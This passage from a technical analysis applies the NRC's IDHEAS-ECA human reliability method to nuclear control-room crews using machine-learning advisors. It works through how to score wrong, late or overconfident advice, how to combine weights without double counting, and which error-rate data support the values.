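where *P*c is the probability of failing through a cognitive error when time is sufficient, and *P*t is the probability that the time required exceeds the time available. The right-hand side is 1 minus the chance that everything goes well. The same form recurs at each lower level, and when the probabilities are small it gives nearly the same result as adding them up.

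If the action contains *m* critical tasks, and task *i* fails with probability *P*CTi, then

*P*c = 1 − (1 − *P*CT1) × (1 − *P*CT2) × … × (1 − *P*CTm).

If *n* failure modes apply to that task, and the *j*th has probability *P*CFMj, then

*P*CTi = 1 − (1 − *P*CFM1) × (1 − *P*CFM2) × … × (1 − *P*CFMn).

The probability of a single failure mode is

*P*CFM = *P*base × [1 + (*w*1 − 1) + (*w*2 − 1) + …] ÷ *Re*.

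Each *w* is the weight of one adverse condition from the 17 other factors. It is a ratio of two error rates,

*w* = (error rate with the condition) ÷ (error rate without it),

so a weight of 1 changes nothing. *Re* is the recovery factor. It stays at 1 unless the analyst can show that the crew would catch and correct the error in time, and the NRC gives no reference values for it.

The base value combines the three base factors:

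*P*base = 1 − (1 − *P*INF) × (1 − *P*SF) × (1 − *P*TC),

where INF stands for information, SF for scenario familiarity and TC for task complexity. Each term comes from a table and is zero if the factor has no impact. For example, a crew diagnosing a rarely practiced accident (0.1) from key readings that conflict (0.05) has a base value of 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.145. If all three terms are zero, the analyst enters a lowest value instead, which is 0.0001 for detection and action execution and 0.001 for the other three failure modes.

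This arithmetic still needs testing. The areas for further research listed in IDHEAS-G include validating its quantification model and providing guidance on how several factors combine. The NRC also paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to evaluate the technical basis for the form of the model used in IDHEAS-ECA.

### Familiar to the crew or to the model

The NRC gives these base values for scenario familiarity. The factor doesn't apply to interteam coordination.

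| Attribute | Detection | Understanding, decisionmaking | Action execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine task or well-trained scenario | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Known scenario with unpredictable dynamics | 0.00066 | 0.0066 | 0.00066 |
| Trained on but infrequently performed | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Preference for a wrong strategy, or mismatched mental model | – | 0.026 | – |
| Unfamiliar elements in the scenario | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
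| Unfamiliar and rarely performed | 0.012 | 0.1 | 0.033 |
| Extremely rare, such as the Fukushima accident | 0.033 | 0.3 | 0.35 |

The familiarity attributes describe what people have practiced and whether they have a mental model of the situation. The analyst should therefore score the crew's familiarity, even if the advisor was trained on ten thousand simulated runs of the same accident. The training data affect how often the advisor is wrong, and the analyst should account for that error rate in the event-tree branch for advisor errors. On that branch, wrong advice affects the crew's score through the information factor.

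The formula handles the combination of wrong advice and an unfamiliar accident poorly. If the analyst scores wrong advice as misleading information, with a base value of 0.3, a crew that knows the accident well misdiagnoses it with probability 0.3, and a crew that rarely practices it does so with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37. Practice would probably make a much larger difference, because a crew that has seen the accident many times on the simulator can compare the advice with that experience. The formula treats the two difficulties as independent, so it can't represent how familiarity with the accident helps protect a crew from bad advice.

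Correct advice doesn't make an accident familiar to the crew. A lack of plans and procedures is one sign of an extremely rare scenario, and an advisor that proposes a sound plan partly fills that gap. But the crew still has no mental model of the accident and can't tell from the screen whether the plan is sound. An analyst who lowers the familiarity score from 0.3 to 0.1 because of the advisor should have simulator runs that support the change.

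A wrong recommendation that appears during the accident counts as misleading information, which has a base value of 0.3, even if the crew follows it because of automation bias. "Preference for a wrong strategy", which has a base value of 0.026, describes a preference that the crew had before the accident. That attribute fits a lasting effect of advice. If an advisor has recommended restoring main feedwater in nearly every simulator session for five years, the crew may lean toward that strategy even when the advisor is switched off.

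Two other entries can apply if read loosely. An advisor that changes its recommended goal every few minutes creates the "shifting task objectives" that the NRC lists under unpredictable dynamics. The entry for unfamiliar elements includes having to unlearn a technique and apply one with an opposing philosophy. That could describe the first months after installation, when operators who learned to build a diagnosis from readings have to start from the advisor's label and work backward.

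### Wrong, late and overconfident advice

Information availability and reliability affects only understanding and decisionmaking, and its values are the same for both. The last column lists advice that each level could cover.

| Level | Base value | NRC description | Possible use for advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporarily incomplete | 0.005 | Feedback comes too late to correct a wrong decision, or the sources are badly organized | The advisor corrects its own error after the crew has acted |
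| Moderately incomplete | 0.05 | A small portion of key information is missing | The display omits one reading that the model doesn't use |
| Largely incomplete | 0.2 | Key information is masked or missing | The display shows a conclusion in place of the readings |
| Low unreliability | 0.01 | People know the source may be temporarily unreliable, or the information ages before they use it | The advice rests on data that are ten minutes old |
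| Moderate unreliability | 0.05 | People will likely recognize that the source could be unreliable, or key information conflicts | A wrong label has a low confidence score |
| High unreliability | 0.1 | Key information is highly uncertain | The advisor keeps switching between two diagnoses, and the crew has no other source |
| Extreme unreliability | 0.3 | Key information is misleading or inaccurate | A wrong label has a high confidence score |

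Wrong advice is the hardest case to score under information availability and reliability. The NRC's definition covers the information that people need for a task, and it names cues and instrument readings. A failed level gauge fits this definition because the crew needs the level and gets a false reading. A wrong diagnosis from an advisor fits less well, because it is a conclusion drawn from readings that may all be correct and in plain view.

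One way to score wrong advice is to ask whether the crew would have all the information it needs without the advisor. If it would not, perhaps because the advisor estimates a value that no working sensor measures, a wrong output is misleading key information, and 0.3 is a fair reading of the table. If the gauges are sufficient, the table read literally gives 0.05, because the advice conflicts with good information.

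The literal reading, which gives 0.05, is probably too low. The students in Skitka's experiment followed 65 percent of the wrong directives despite having reliable gauges, and nobody has shown that licensed crews would follow only 5 percent. Until someone measures the rate for crews, 0.3 is the more defensible value for wrong advice, and the analyst should record that it comes from a different kind of failure. If using 0.05 instead would change the plant's decision, the analyst should report both results.

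Late advice can enter the calculation in three places. Waiting for it raises *P*t, like any other delay. If the wait makes the crew hurry, the analyst also scores time pressure, one of the 17 other factors. This doesn't count the delay twice, because *P*t assumes that people work at a normal pace. Advice that arrives promptly but describes the plant as it was ten minutes ago belongs in the table above, under information that ages before people use it. The value of 0.01 given there assumes that the change is small or that the crew knows about the delay. If the steam generators have emptied in the meantime and the screen shows no time stamp, that value doesn't apply, because the advice is wrong.

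A model's overconfidence matters because the levels depend partly on whether people recognize that a source is unreliable. Suppose two equally accurate models both display "loss of coolant accident" when a tube has ruptured, one with a confidence score of 0.55 and the other with 0.97. The crew can see from the 0.55 that the label may be wrong, which could justify a base error probability of 0.05. The 0.97 gives them no apparent reason to check, which points to 0.3, six times higher. The lower probability is justified only if operators know what the confidence score means and act on it, and a plant would have to demonstrate that in its simulator.

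An analyst who doesn't use an event-tree branch has to choose one level that averages over right and wrong advice, and the table's values suggest how. If wrong advice leads to failure with probability 0.3 and right advice never does, an advisor that is wrong in a fraction *q* of cases adds 0.3 × *q* to the base error probability. Low unreliability (0.01) then corresponds to an advisor that is wrong about 3 percent of the time, moderate (0.05) to 17 percent and high (0.1) to 33 percent. The advisor that is wrong 6 percent of the time adds 0.018, which falls between low and moderate. The IDHEAS-ECA software can interpolate between the levels on a scale from 1 to 10. The branch is still the better choice, because the average hides the link between two actions that rely on the same wrong output.

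### When advice simplifies the task and when it complicates it

The NRC measures task complexity by the number and variety of items people must handle and how those items relate to each other. It gives each failure mode its own list of attributes. The table lists the attributes that matter most for machine-learning advice, with their base values.

| Failure mode | Complexity that advice can remove | Complexity that advice can add |
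|---|---|---|
| Detection | Comparing readings to find an abnormality (0.001); criteria with complex logic (0.01); no alarm or rule to prompt detection (0.1) | Splitting attention between sources (0.001) |
| Understanding | Many messages to decipher (0.01 to 0.3); several relations to combine (0.02 to 0.3) | Several possible states to distinguish (0.01); conflicting information (0.1) |
| Decisionmaking | Developing a plan (0.05); combining many types of cues with complex logic (0.17) | Several strategies to choose from (0.012); competing goals (0.14) |
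| Action execution | Complicated or ambiguous criteria (0.01) | Working from more than one procedure (0.005) |
| Interteam coordination | Highly complex messages (0.05) | A complex or ambiguous authorization chain (0.01) |

Machine-learning advice improves detection most where no alarm or rule exists and the crew relies on experience alone. There, a model that flags unusual patterns gives the crew a cue. The base value could then fall from 0.1 to 0.001 if the only remaining difficulty is splitting attention between the model and the panel.

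For understanding, the attributes about messages and relations describe work that a diagnostic model does. The base value is 0.01 for fewer than 11 messages to decipher and 0.3 for more than 20. For combining relations, it is 0.02 for two, 0.045 for three, 0.1 for four, and 0.3 for more than four. An operator who infers a tube rupture from steam-line radiation, steam generator levels, mismatched flows and rising charging flow is combining about four relations. If the model labels the event correctly and the operator accepts the label, he can skip that work.

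An operator who checks the advisor's label properly has to relate the same four readings to each other again. An analyst therefore can't claim both that the advisor removes the complexity and that the crew reliably catches the advisor's mistakes. To be consistent, the analyst removes the complexity attribute on the branch where the advice is right and restores it where the advice is wrong. Some checks take less work than a full diagnosis, such as looking at the one reading that would rule the label out. An advisor that points to this reading removes some of the complexity and still lets the operator check the label.

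When the crew and the advisor disagree, the analyst could score "conflicts in key information" (0.05) under the information factor or "conflicting information, cues, or symptoms" (0.1) under task complexity. Both entries describe the same difficulty, so the analyst should score only one. The complexity entry fits better if every gauge is sound, because the crew's problem is then to explain the disagreement.

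In decisionmaking, a recommendation can save the crew from having to devise a plan, which helps most where no procedure applies. It can also complicate a choice that the procedure had made simple. The worked example in the NRC's worksheet assumes that operators don't hesitate to start feed and bleed. If they do, the analyst should score competing goals, an attribute that applies when operators are reluctant to act and have a viable alternative. An advisor that displays "restore main feedwater first, 80 percent chance of success" supplies that alternative, and the base error probability for decisionmaking then rises from 0.001 to 0.14.

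The same list gives a base value of 0.1 to decisions that need expertise spread among "multiple individuals or parties" who may not share the same information. This entry concerns people who have to reach a decision together. The analyst should not count the advisor as a party, even though it may lack information that the crew has, because it takes no part in the decision unless the crew gives it one. The analyst should use the entry only for cases such as a vendor's engineer having to interpret the output for the shift supervisor.

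### How much credit a good advisor can earn

Every attribute in IDHEAS-ECA makes errors more likely, so an analyst cannot give a factor a positive score. According to the NRC, favorable conditions can eliminate an attribute and return its factor to "no impact", as good training does for an unfamiliar scenario, or they can ease attributes of other factors. They may also give the crew more chances to recover from an error.

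A good advisor can therefore help only by removing difficulties that the crew would otherwise have. In the feed-and-bleed example, none of the three base factors affects understanding or decisionmaking, so both start from the lowest value, 0.001. Even a perfect advisor would not lower that value, and an imperfect one would raise it because its wrong outputs would introduce misleading information.

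Under this scoring, the advisor's value depends on how hard the task is without it. Suppose correct advice removes all the complexity of a diagnosis, which reduces the base error probability to 0.001, and wrong advice leaves the complexity in place and adds misleading information, scored at 0.3. The last column gives the share of wrong advice above which the crew does better without the advisor.

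| Relations to combine | Failure without advice | Failure with wrong advice | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0% |
| Two | 0.02 | 0.314 | 6% |
| Three | 0.045 | 0.332 | 13% |
| Four | 0.1 | 0.37 | 27% |
| More than four | 0.3 | 0.51 | 59% |

An advisor that is wrong 6 percent of the time harms a simple diagnosis, makes no difference to one with two relations and helps considerably with four. These rates depend on the borrowed value of 0.3, and they favor the advisor because they assume that correct advice leaves the crew nothing difficult to do. Even so, they suggest that a plant should use diagnostic advice for complicated accidents and rely on the procedures for simple ones.

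The lowest value may be too high for a crew that uses an advisor. The NRC assumes that it is the best a crew with peer checking and supervision can achieve, but an advisor is a different kind of check from a colleague. If its mistakes rarely coincided with the crew's, the two together could fail less than once in a thousand times. To claim this, an analyst has to model the advisor as separate equipment and show that the advisor and crew don't tend to fail in the same accidents.

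An analyst can go below the lowest base value more easily by using the formula's recovery factor, *Re*. In an example in the NRC's worksheet, an analyst sets *Re* to 2 by judgment. Doing the same for an advisor that watches the plant would halve a probability of 0.001 to 0.0005. The NRC warns that such credit can count a benefit twice, because the base values already reflect people checking their work. It reserves a separate recovery factor for cases where something specific in the work process prompts the crew to correct its error. An advisor might qualify if it raises an alarm whenever the plant doesn't respond as the diagnosis predicts, provided that a different model made the diagnosis and an operator is assigned to watch for the alarm.

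## Scoring the interface, transparency, training and other modifying factors

The three base factors set a starting error probability. The analyst then scales it using the weights of any adverse conditions under the other 17 factors. IDHEAS-ECA combines these weights by adding up the amounts by which they exceed 1.

### Adding weights or multiplying them

Suppose a crew has to make a diagnosis with a base error probability of 0.01. The operators can't predict how their advisor behaves (weight 2), and the procedure is ambiguous (weight 5). The method gives

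0.01 × (1 + 1 + 4) = 0.06,

and multiplying the weights would give 0.01 × 2 × 5 = 0.1. For any two weights, the difference between the two rules is

*w*1 × *w*2 − (*w*1 + *w*2 − 1) = (*w*1 − 1) × (*w*2 − 1).

The choice of rule hardly matters for small weights. But for weights of 30 and 10, which the NRC assigns to two conditions discussed below, adding gives 39 and multiplying gives 300.

*Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors* (Baweja, Coles and colleagues, 2023) is a review that the NRC commissioned from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Baweja and colleagues examined older methods and interviewed eight developers and researchers. Most of the older methods multiply the effects of different factors, which the interviewees generally attributed to historical convention. Studies that tested conditions together, such as heat and noise,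 mostly found that their effects add. That supports the NRC's additive rule, but many of the studies covered only one or two factors, and all but one of the interviewees who discussed the question thought that factors interact. None of the older methods separates base factors from modifying ones as IDHEAS does. Baweja and colleagues found no support for that division, though they don't rule it out.

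Adding the weights doesn't keep the result below 1. When Baweja and colleagues combined the three most severe weights for each failure mode in 3,671 scenarios, the "probability" exceeded 1 in 86 percent of them for understanding and 80 percent for decisionmaking. The highest value was 48. (Their main text gives a range of about 1 to nearly 50 percent, which doesn't match their own table and may confuse the percentages with the highest values.)

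Those scenarios were deliberately extreme, but wrong advice can push the calculated probability above 1 even with ordinary weights. If misleading information sets the base value at 0.3, any total weight above 3.3 does this. Baweja and colleagues recommend an S-shaped correction that keeps the results in the same order and leaves the base value unchanged when no weight applies. One simple correction of this kind multiplies the odds instead of the probability. With a base value of 0.3 and a weight of 10, the odds rise from 0.43 to 4.3, giving a probability of 0.81 instead of 3. Nobody has tested this correction on operators with advisors, and an analyst who uses it should disclose that.

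### Conditions that an advisor can trigger

The NRC's worksheet supplies ready-made sentences for rating most of the 17 factors "no impact" when the work takes place in the main control room. For the interface, the reason given is that the room's design "complies with regulatory requirements". An analyst should check these sentences before reusing them for a machine-learning advisor, because approval of the original panel is weak evidence about a screen that the plant added later.

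The table gives one attribute for each factor that advice is likely to affect. The attributes and weights come from the NRC, and the other columns are inferences from its wording.

| Factor | Attribute and weight | Advisor condition that triggers it | Condition that does not | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System and instrumentation transparency | Failure modes not transparent: 2 for understanding | Operators don't know which sensor faults mislead the model | Nobody can interpret the network's internal values, but operators know when it fails | Operators' predictions of its output for a set of sensor faults |
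| Human-system interface | Related information scattered: 1.5 for detection, 2 for understanding | The label and the readings behind it are on different panels | The label is wrong but appears beside the readings | Eye tracking or timed searches |
| Procedures | No guidance to seek confirming data when data may mislead: 30 for understanding and decisionmaking | Crews may act on the label without checking a named reading | The old procedure and its checks remain in force | The procedure's text, and crews' behavior in runs with wrong advice |
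| Training | Not trained to seek confirmation before dismissing critical data: 10 for understanding and decisionmaking | Operators have practised only with correct advice, which taught them to discount a gauge that disagrees | Operators can't explain the algorithm but have practised checking and overruling it | Training records and an unannounced session with wrong advice |
| Teamwork and organization | Unclear responsibilities: 1.5 for every failure mode | Nobody has settled who may reject a recommendation | Operators disagree, but the supervisor clearly decides | Separate interviews with each crew member |
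| Work processes | Missing or ineffective peer checking: 10 for detection and execution, 1.1 for understanding and decisionmaking | The second operator checks only the advisor's screen | The second operator reads the gauges | Observation of ordinary shifts |
| Multitasking, interruption and distraction | Diagnosing while doing other tasks: 3 to 30 for understanding | The advisor demands answers about other equipment during a diagnosis | The operator checks the advisor's label, which is part of the diagnosis | The number and length of prompts in simulator runs |
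| Time pressure and stress | Perceived urgency: 2 for detection and understanding, 1.15 for decisionmaking, 3 for execution | A countdown makes the crew feel rushed | Advice arrives late, but the crew knows it has plenty of time | The crew's estimate of the time left, compared with the actual time |

The NRC's transparency factor depends on whether personnel can predict what a system will do and how it fails, whereas discussions of machine learning call a model opaque if people can't follow its calculations. Under the NRC's factor, an explanation helps only if it improves those predictions. A language model that changes its diagnosis when an operator rewords the question is not transparent in this sense, even if its reasons sound clear.

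The two main transparency weights apply only to understanding. If the advisor recommends an action instead of a diagnosis, the analyst can add at most 1.1 under decisionmaking, for systems that don't behave or reset as intended. The NRC uses 1.1 as a placeholder where the literature shows harm but gives no numbers, and 1.2 where there are performance data that it can't convert into error rates. A weight of 1.1 may therefore mean that the effect hasn't been measured and could be large.

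In IDHEAS, no interface attribute affects decisionmaking. If an operator can accept a recommendation with one click but must type a reason for rejecting it, the analyst cannot score that difference under the interface factor. Yet in the randomized experiment with 2,784 participants, extra effort made people less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion. Under the NRC's convention, that result would justify at least a placeholder of 1.2.

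For confidence scores, the closest interface attribute is "inconsistent interpretation of displays", with a weight of 5.7 for understanding. It applies if one operator reads 0.9 as the chance that the diagnosis is right and another reads it as the severity of the accident. A plant can check for this by asking each operator privately what the number means. For alarm displays, Xing and Chang point to two other attributes, scattered information and poor salience against a crowded background. An alarm filter could trigger both if it moves filtered alarms to a long scrolling list.

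The NRC gives a weight of 14 to inadequate training or experience with information sources, including their limitations and failure modes. This attribute best describes a crew that has never learned when its advisor fails, but the weight applies only to detection. For a misdiagnosis, the analyst has to use narrower attributes, such as the one in the table or "premature termination of critical data collection", which has a weight of 15 for understanding.

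The work-process weights for missing checks are also low for understanding and decisionmaking. If nobody else checks a diagnosis, the estimate rises by only 10 percent, because the weight of 1.1 is a placeholder. That figure is therefore not evidence that a plant would do little harm by dropping its second reader after installing an advisor.

Time pressure depends on how much time the crew believes is left, so a countdown that shows too little time makes errors more likely even if the actual time available hasn't changed. An accurate countdown might reduce the pressure. If simulator runs showed that it kept the crew from feeling hurried in the feed-and-bleed example, the analyst could drop the weight of 3 for execution.

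Mental fatigue has one attribute that partly covers an operator who has monitored a reliable advisor for hours before it fails. The attribute applies to a sudden rise in workload after a long quiet period, but not to the boredom during that period. Its weight is 1.2 for detection, understanding and execution.

### Can experiments on advice supply weights?

Calculating a weight requires two error rates for the same task, one with the condition and one without. When the task involves an advisor, researchers have to report these rates separately for right and wrong advice, because a change in the display can reduce one kind of error and increase the other. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, for example, one change of presentation multiplied the rate of rejecting right advice by 0.7 and the rate of accepting wrong advice by 1.15, though the researchers did not count the increase as detectable.

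No weight in the NRC's tables is below 1, so an analyst using these results would have to score one presentation as adverse when the advice is right and the other as adverse when it is wrong. A single weight for "poor presentation of advice" would not show this trade-off.

Studies of explanations provide less evidence for setting weights. In the large clinical study that Stein describes, adding explanations to biased advice made no significant difference, so the study doesn't justify a weight much above 1 for an advisor without explanations. Ternus (2024) tested explanations in an advisory system for pilots. In the second session, participants who received more detail gave higher ratings when asked whether they had enough information to trust the system adequately. These ratings can't be converted into a weight, because a pilot who feels well informed may still follow a wrong recommendation.

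The same problem affects much of the research on transparency. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers autonomous ships, reports that most studies measure trust with questionnaires. It also concludes that transparency doesn't always lead people to trust a system to the right degree, because the effect depends on the system's reliability and on biases from earlier training.

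Evidence on confidence displays is harder to apply. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* cites an experiment on how an AI system's stated accuracy, and analogies that explain it, affect reliance. Even if such an experiment reported suitable error rates, the resulting weight would apply to a statement about the system's overall accuracy, whereas an operator who sees "0.97" beside a diagnosis is judging that diagnosis. A simulator study could show crews the same wrong diagnosis with high and low confidence scores and compare how often they adopt it.

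In the later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, training about automation bias reduced commission errors, which mostly concern understanding and decisionmaking, but not omission errors, which mostly concern detection. The NRC's table has the opposite pattern, applying the weight for not knowing a source's limitations only to detection. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the training covered automation bias in general rather than how one particular source fails. Still, the experiment gives an analyst reason to doubt that training on an advisor's errors matters only for detection.

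Training also differs from experience on the job. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, ran two experiments on how an aid's effects depend on the operator's experience with it and on how work is divided between operator and aid. Comparing performance on the same task before and after people have seen the aid fail would be a suitable way to estimate a weight for experience with its errors.

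Some existing results give ratios for general expertise. When the AI was wrong, non-expert tutors erred 1.14 times as often as expert tutors. Inexperienced radiologists erred about 1.5 times as often as the most experienced, who got 54.5 percent of those cases wrong. The NRC's weight for an inexperienced operator is 3, but tripling an error rate of 54.5 percent would put it above 100 percent. Tutoring and mammography are poor substitutes for reactor operation, so these ratios shouldn't replace the NRC's value. They do suggest that a weight can be far too large when the advice is wrong and most people follow it.

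### Scoring one difficulty only once

The NRC illustrates double counting with two attributes, C22 and PG2. C22, a task complexity attribute with a base value of 0.012, applies when a procedure offers several strategies. PG2, which has a weight of 1.6 for decisionmaking, applies when the procedure's wording requires judgment. Choosing a strategy requires judgment, so an analyst might score both and get 0.012 × 1.6 = 0.019. The NRC says to score only C22, because it already includes that judgment. PG2 is for a different difficulty, such as a single instruction whose wording is hard to interpret.

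An opaque advisor creates the same problem across three factors. Suppose a tube has ruptured, and the advisor displays "loss of coolant accident, 0.97". The readings that would expose the mistake are on another panel, and the operators don't know when the model fails. An analyst could score misleading information (0.3), a failure mode that isn't transparent (2) and scattered information (2):

0.3 × (1 + 1 + 1) = 0.9.

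Scoring the advisor's unpredictable behavior as well, which is another transparency attribute with a weight of 2, would raise the result to 1.2.

The analyst can avoid counting one fact twice by writing down the fact that justifies each score. Choosing 0.3 instead of 0.05 already means assuming that the crew has no apparent reason to doubt the source. If that is because operators don't know when the model fails, applying the transparency weight counts their ignorance again. The scattered readings are a separate fact, because they would slow the diagnosis even if the crew distrusted the label. Their weight of 2 therefore applies, and the estimate is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. If the readings were beside the label, it would be 0.3. The transparency weight is still useful when the advice is right, because operators who can't predict the model may reject a correct diagnosis.

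Missing guidance to seek confirming data needs the same care. For a diagnosis with a base value of 0.01 before accounting for the advice, applying the weight of 30 for missing guidance gives 0.3, the same as scoring the advice as misleading information. Applying both gives about 9. The two scores describe much the same hazard, a crew that believes misleading data and has nothing prompting it to check them. Under the NRC's rule, the analyst should keep the base factor and record the missing guidance as something the plant can fix.

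Double counting can also happen within one factor. If a plant leaves the advisor out of its formal training program, an analyst may score the training as highly infrequent, which has a weight of 10 for decisionmaking. Another attribute, poor administrative control of training, covers the same omission and also has a weight of 10, so scoring both counts the omission twice and gives a combined weight of 19.

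### Do advisors need factors of their own?

*Report 5* recommends adding four factors: the AI system's reliability, the correctness of its recommendation, the calibration of operators' trust, and the quality of communication between operator and AI. The correctness of the recommendation and the AI system's measured error rate belong in the event tree.

Reliability also affects how much people rely on the advisor, and the wiki page *IDHEAS-ECA* treats it as a factor in the probability of automation bias. But a more reliable advisor may make the crew less likely to question it when it is wrong. An analyst who gave high reliability a favorable score would then underestimate the failure probability on the branch where the advice is wrong. The information factor already accounts for part of this, because its levels depend on whether people know that a source may be unreliable.

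Trust is hard to score for a similar reason. Too much trust is harmful when the advice is wrong, and too little is harmful when it is right, so a single trust score has no consistent effect on the error probability. Trust is also hard to observe, except through questionnaires or how often people accept right and wrong advice. The causes of misplaced trust are easier to assess, and existing attributes already cover several of them, including failure modes that aren't transparent and training that never taught operators to look for confirmation. Communication quality mostly divides into how the interface presents advice and how predictably the advisor answers questions.

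New factors may be worth adding despite this overlap, because the existing attributes are scattered over several tables and easy to miss. A worksheet line labeled "trust in the advisor" would prompt an analyst to consider that trust.

A long list of factors also adds noise to the estimate, according to one of the developers whom Baweja and colleagues interviewed. The developers generally agreed that only a few factors matter much for any one action. NARA, an earlier nuclear method, kept 18 of the 38 conditions in its predecessor, and about 30 assessors agreed that the others were mainly of academic interest.

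The existing attributes can represent most of what the proposals describe for understanding. They cover decisionmaking less well, because the interface has no weight there and transparency has only placeholders. The attribute for experience with a source's limitations doesn't apply to understanding or decisionmaking, so it can't represent a crew that has stopped checking advice after months of it being correct. Extending these attributes to the missing failure modes would be a smaller change than adding four factors, and it would keep the causes of over-reliance separate. Each new entry would need error rates from crews who receive wrong advice, or it would have to start as a placeholder.

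## What data exist for these error probabilities

IDHEAS-ECA takes its base values and weights from IDHEAS-DATA, the NRC's collection of human error data. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a 2021 draft by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, describes how NRC staff built it. They gathered error rates from nuclear simulators, maintenance records, studies of pilots, drivers and pharmacists, laboratory experiments and expert estimates, and sorted them into 27 tables. Three tables cover the base factors and 17 cover the factors that supply weights. The other seven cover the lowest achievable error rates, interactions between factors, task times, dependency, recovery and the main causes of failure.

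Xing and colleagues advise practitioners to check the draft's entries before using them, because nobody had independently verified them. Some entries may have changed since the draft, as the NRC released the current edition, *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (RIL 2025-01), in January 2025 and *A Human Error Handbook and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA* that July.

### How a study becomes a weight or a base value

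For each study, the staff decide which failure mode the errors belong to and which attribute describes the conditions. In one experiment from the weight tables, Altmann and colleagues interrupted people carrying out a memorized sequence of steps on a computer. Without interruptions, participants lost their place 2 percent of the time. After interruptions of 3, 13 and 22 seconds, they lost it 4, 10 and 14 percent of the time, which gives weights of 2, 5 and 7 for action execution. Mistakes in carrying out the correct step stayed at 2 percent throughout. Counting both kinds of error would cut the weight for 22 seconds from 7 to 4, so a weight depends heavily on which errors the researchers count.

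Base error probabilities take more work to derive. One comes from a study by Prinzo and colleagues of how accurately pilots repeated air traffic controllers' messages back over the radio. The NRC staff classified the errors as failures of understanding, because the pilots had to comprehend and relate the items in each message. The error rate rose with the number of topics in one transmission.

| Topics to relate | Readback error rate | Excess over one topic | Base value in IDHEAS-ECA |
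|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.038 | – | – |
| Two | 0.061 | 0.023 | 0.02 |
| Three | 0.085 | 0.047 | 0.045 |
| Four | 0.26 | 0.222 | 0.1 |

The third column shows each rate minus the rate for a single topic. The staff call this kind of subtraction "detaching" and use it to remove the effect of other conditions from a reported rate. The result is close to the NRC's base value for two and three topics, but more than twice the base value for four. The close match suggests that the readback study strongly influenced the table, but the staff also used other data and engineering judgment, which may explain why the NRC's value for four topics is lower.

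The same transmissions also gave error rates by number of key messages, from 0.036 for five to more than 0.5 for over 20. Longer transmissions usually cover more topics, so the two attributes probably overlap. An analyst who scores both for one diagnosis may be counting the same difficulty twice.

The staff combined all these data by hand in 2019, because there were too few for statistical fitting. They gave priority to nuclear data, then to operational data from other industries, then to experiments and expert judgment. If a task needed both understanding and decisionmaking, they split its error rate equally between the two unless the source suggested another division.

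### Training records from licensed operators

The Scenario Authoring, Characterization, and Debriefing Application (SACADA) is an NRC database that records how licensed operators perform in simulator training. Up to April 2019, in scenarios marked as anomalies, operators' diagnoses were unsatisfactory 8 times out of 69 and their decisions once out of 92. These rates differ by a factor of ten, but IDHEAS-ECA gives understanding and decisionmaking the same base value as each other at every level of familiarity. However, the decision rate is based on a single error and is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 percent.

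An unsatisfactory rating is not the same as a human failure event, because a crew can do badly on one training objective and still keep the core cool. Other adverse conditions may also have been present in the same sessions, which would make the recorded error rates higher than unfamiliarity alone would.

### Decision aids in IDHEAS-DATA

The most informative entry on decision aids comes from Sarter and colleagues, who tested pilots under time pressure in simulated icing, some with an additional display of the icing status. Early buffet, a shaking of the aircraft, occurred in 7.9 percent of cases with an accurate display, 20.6 percent with no display and 73.6 percent with an inaccurate display.

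The entry describes the inaccurate condition as "30%" inaccurate, and the 73.6 percent almost certainly covers only the cases in which the display was wrong. If it were an average over all cases, the pilots would have had to fail at least 62 percent of the time when the display was right, three times as often as with no display. On that reading, the display does more harm than good once it is wrong in more than about 19 percent of cases. A display that was wrong 30 percent of the time would give

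0.7 × 0.079 + 0.3 × 0.736 = 0.276,

which is worse than the 0.206 without it.

The icing experiment also helps assess the base value of 0.3 for misleading information, which an analyst would have to borrow for wrong advice. Xing and colleagues list both understanding and decisionmaking as applicable failure modes. Their rules for detaching would first subtract the part due to time pressure, estimated from the accurate condition as 0.079 minus the lowest value of 0.001. That leaves 0.658, or about 0.33 for each failure mode. The staff may have reached 0.3 in another way, but a panel of six experts gave a similar figure. They estimated that licensed crews would fail to use another source of information with probability 0.32 if the main source was wrong but not obviously so, and 0.012 if it was obviously wrong.

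The 0.3 estimate is better supported than a guess, but it covers only one of the two failure modes. An analyst who scores wrong advice only as a failure of understanding will use 0.3, although pilots in that situation failed almost three-quarters of the time. Scoring it under both modes, at 0.3 each, gives 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51.

The break-even error rate also depends on the outcome measure. NRC slides give stall rates for what appears to be the same experiment: 18.1 percent with accurate information, 30 percent with incomplete information and 89 percent with inaccurate information. With these figures, the break-even rate falls from 19 to 17 percent. The draft's text calls the buffet percentages stalls, but its table calls them early buffet, so the warning about checking entries is worth heeding.

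In another entry, Trapsilawati and colleagues studied air traffic controllers who used an automated Conflict Resolution Advisor to keep aircraft apart. The controllers made about twice as many errors without a vertical situation display, which was meant to make the advisor's behavior transparent. That is a weight of 2, the same as the two main transparency weights in IDHEAS-ECA. The nuclear evidence is less clear. In two decades of experiments at the Halden project, transparent automation helped crews in some scenarios and hindered them in others, and the researchers usually varied several conditions at once.

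Neither description suggests that the aid had learned from data. The draft's collection ends in June 2020, before the recent experiments on AI advice.

### Crews with misleading gauges

The most worrying error rate in the draft for reactor crews comes from an experiment without a machine-learning advisor. In the International HRA Empirical Study, seven of ten crews failed to start feed and bleed in time after a simulated loss of feedwater. They had to start it when the level in two steam generators fell below 12 percent, but two of the three level gauges had failed and stayed at 16 and 14 percent, so a crew that took the readings literally would never see the criterion met. A weak condensate pump also kept the crews busy trying to restore feedwater.

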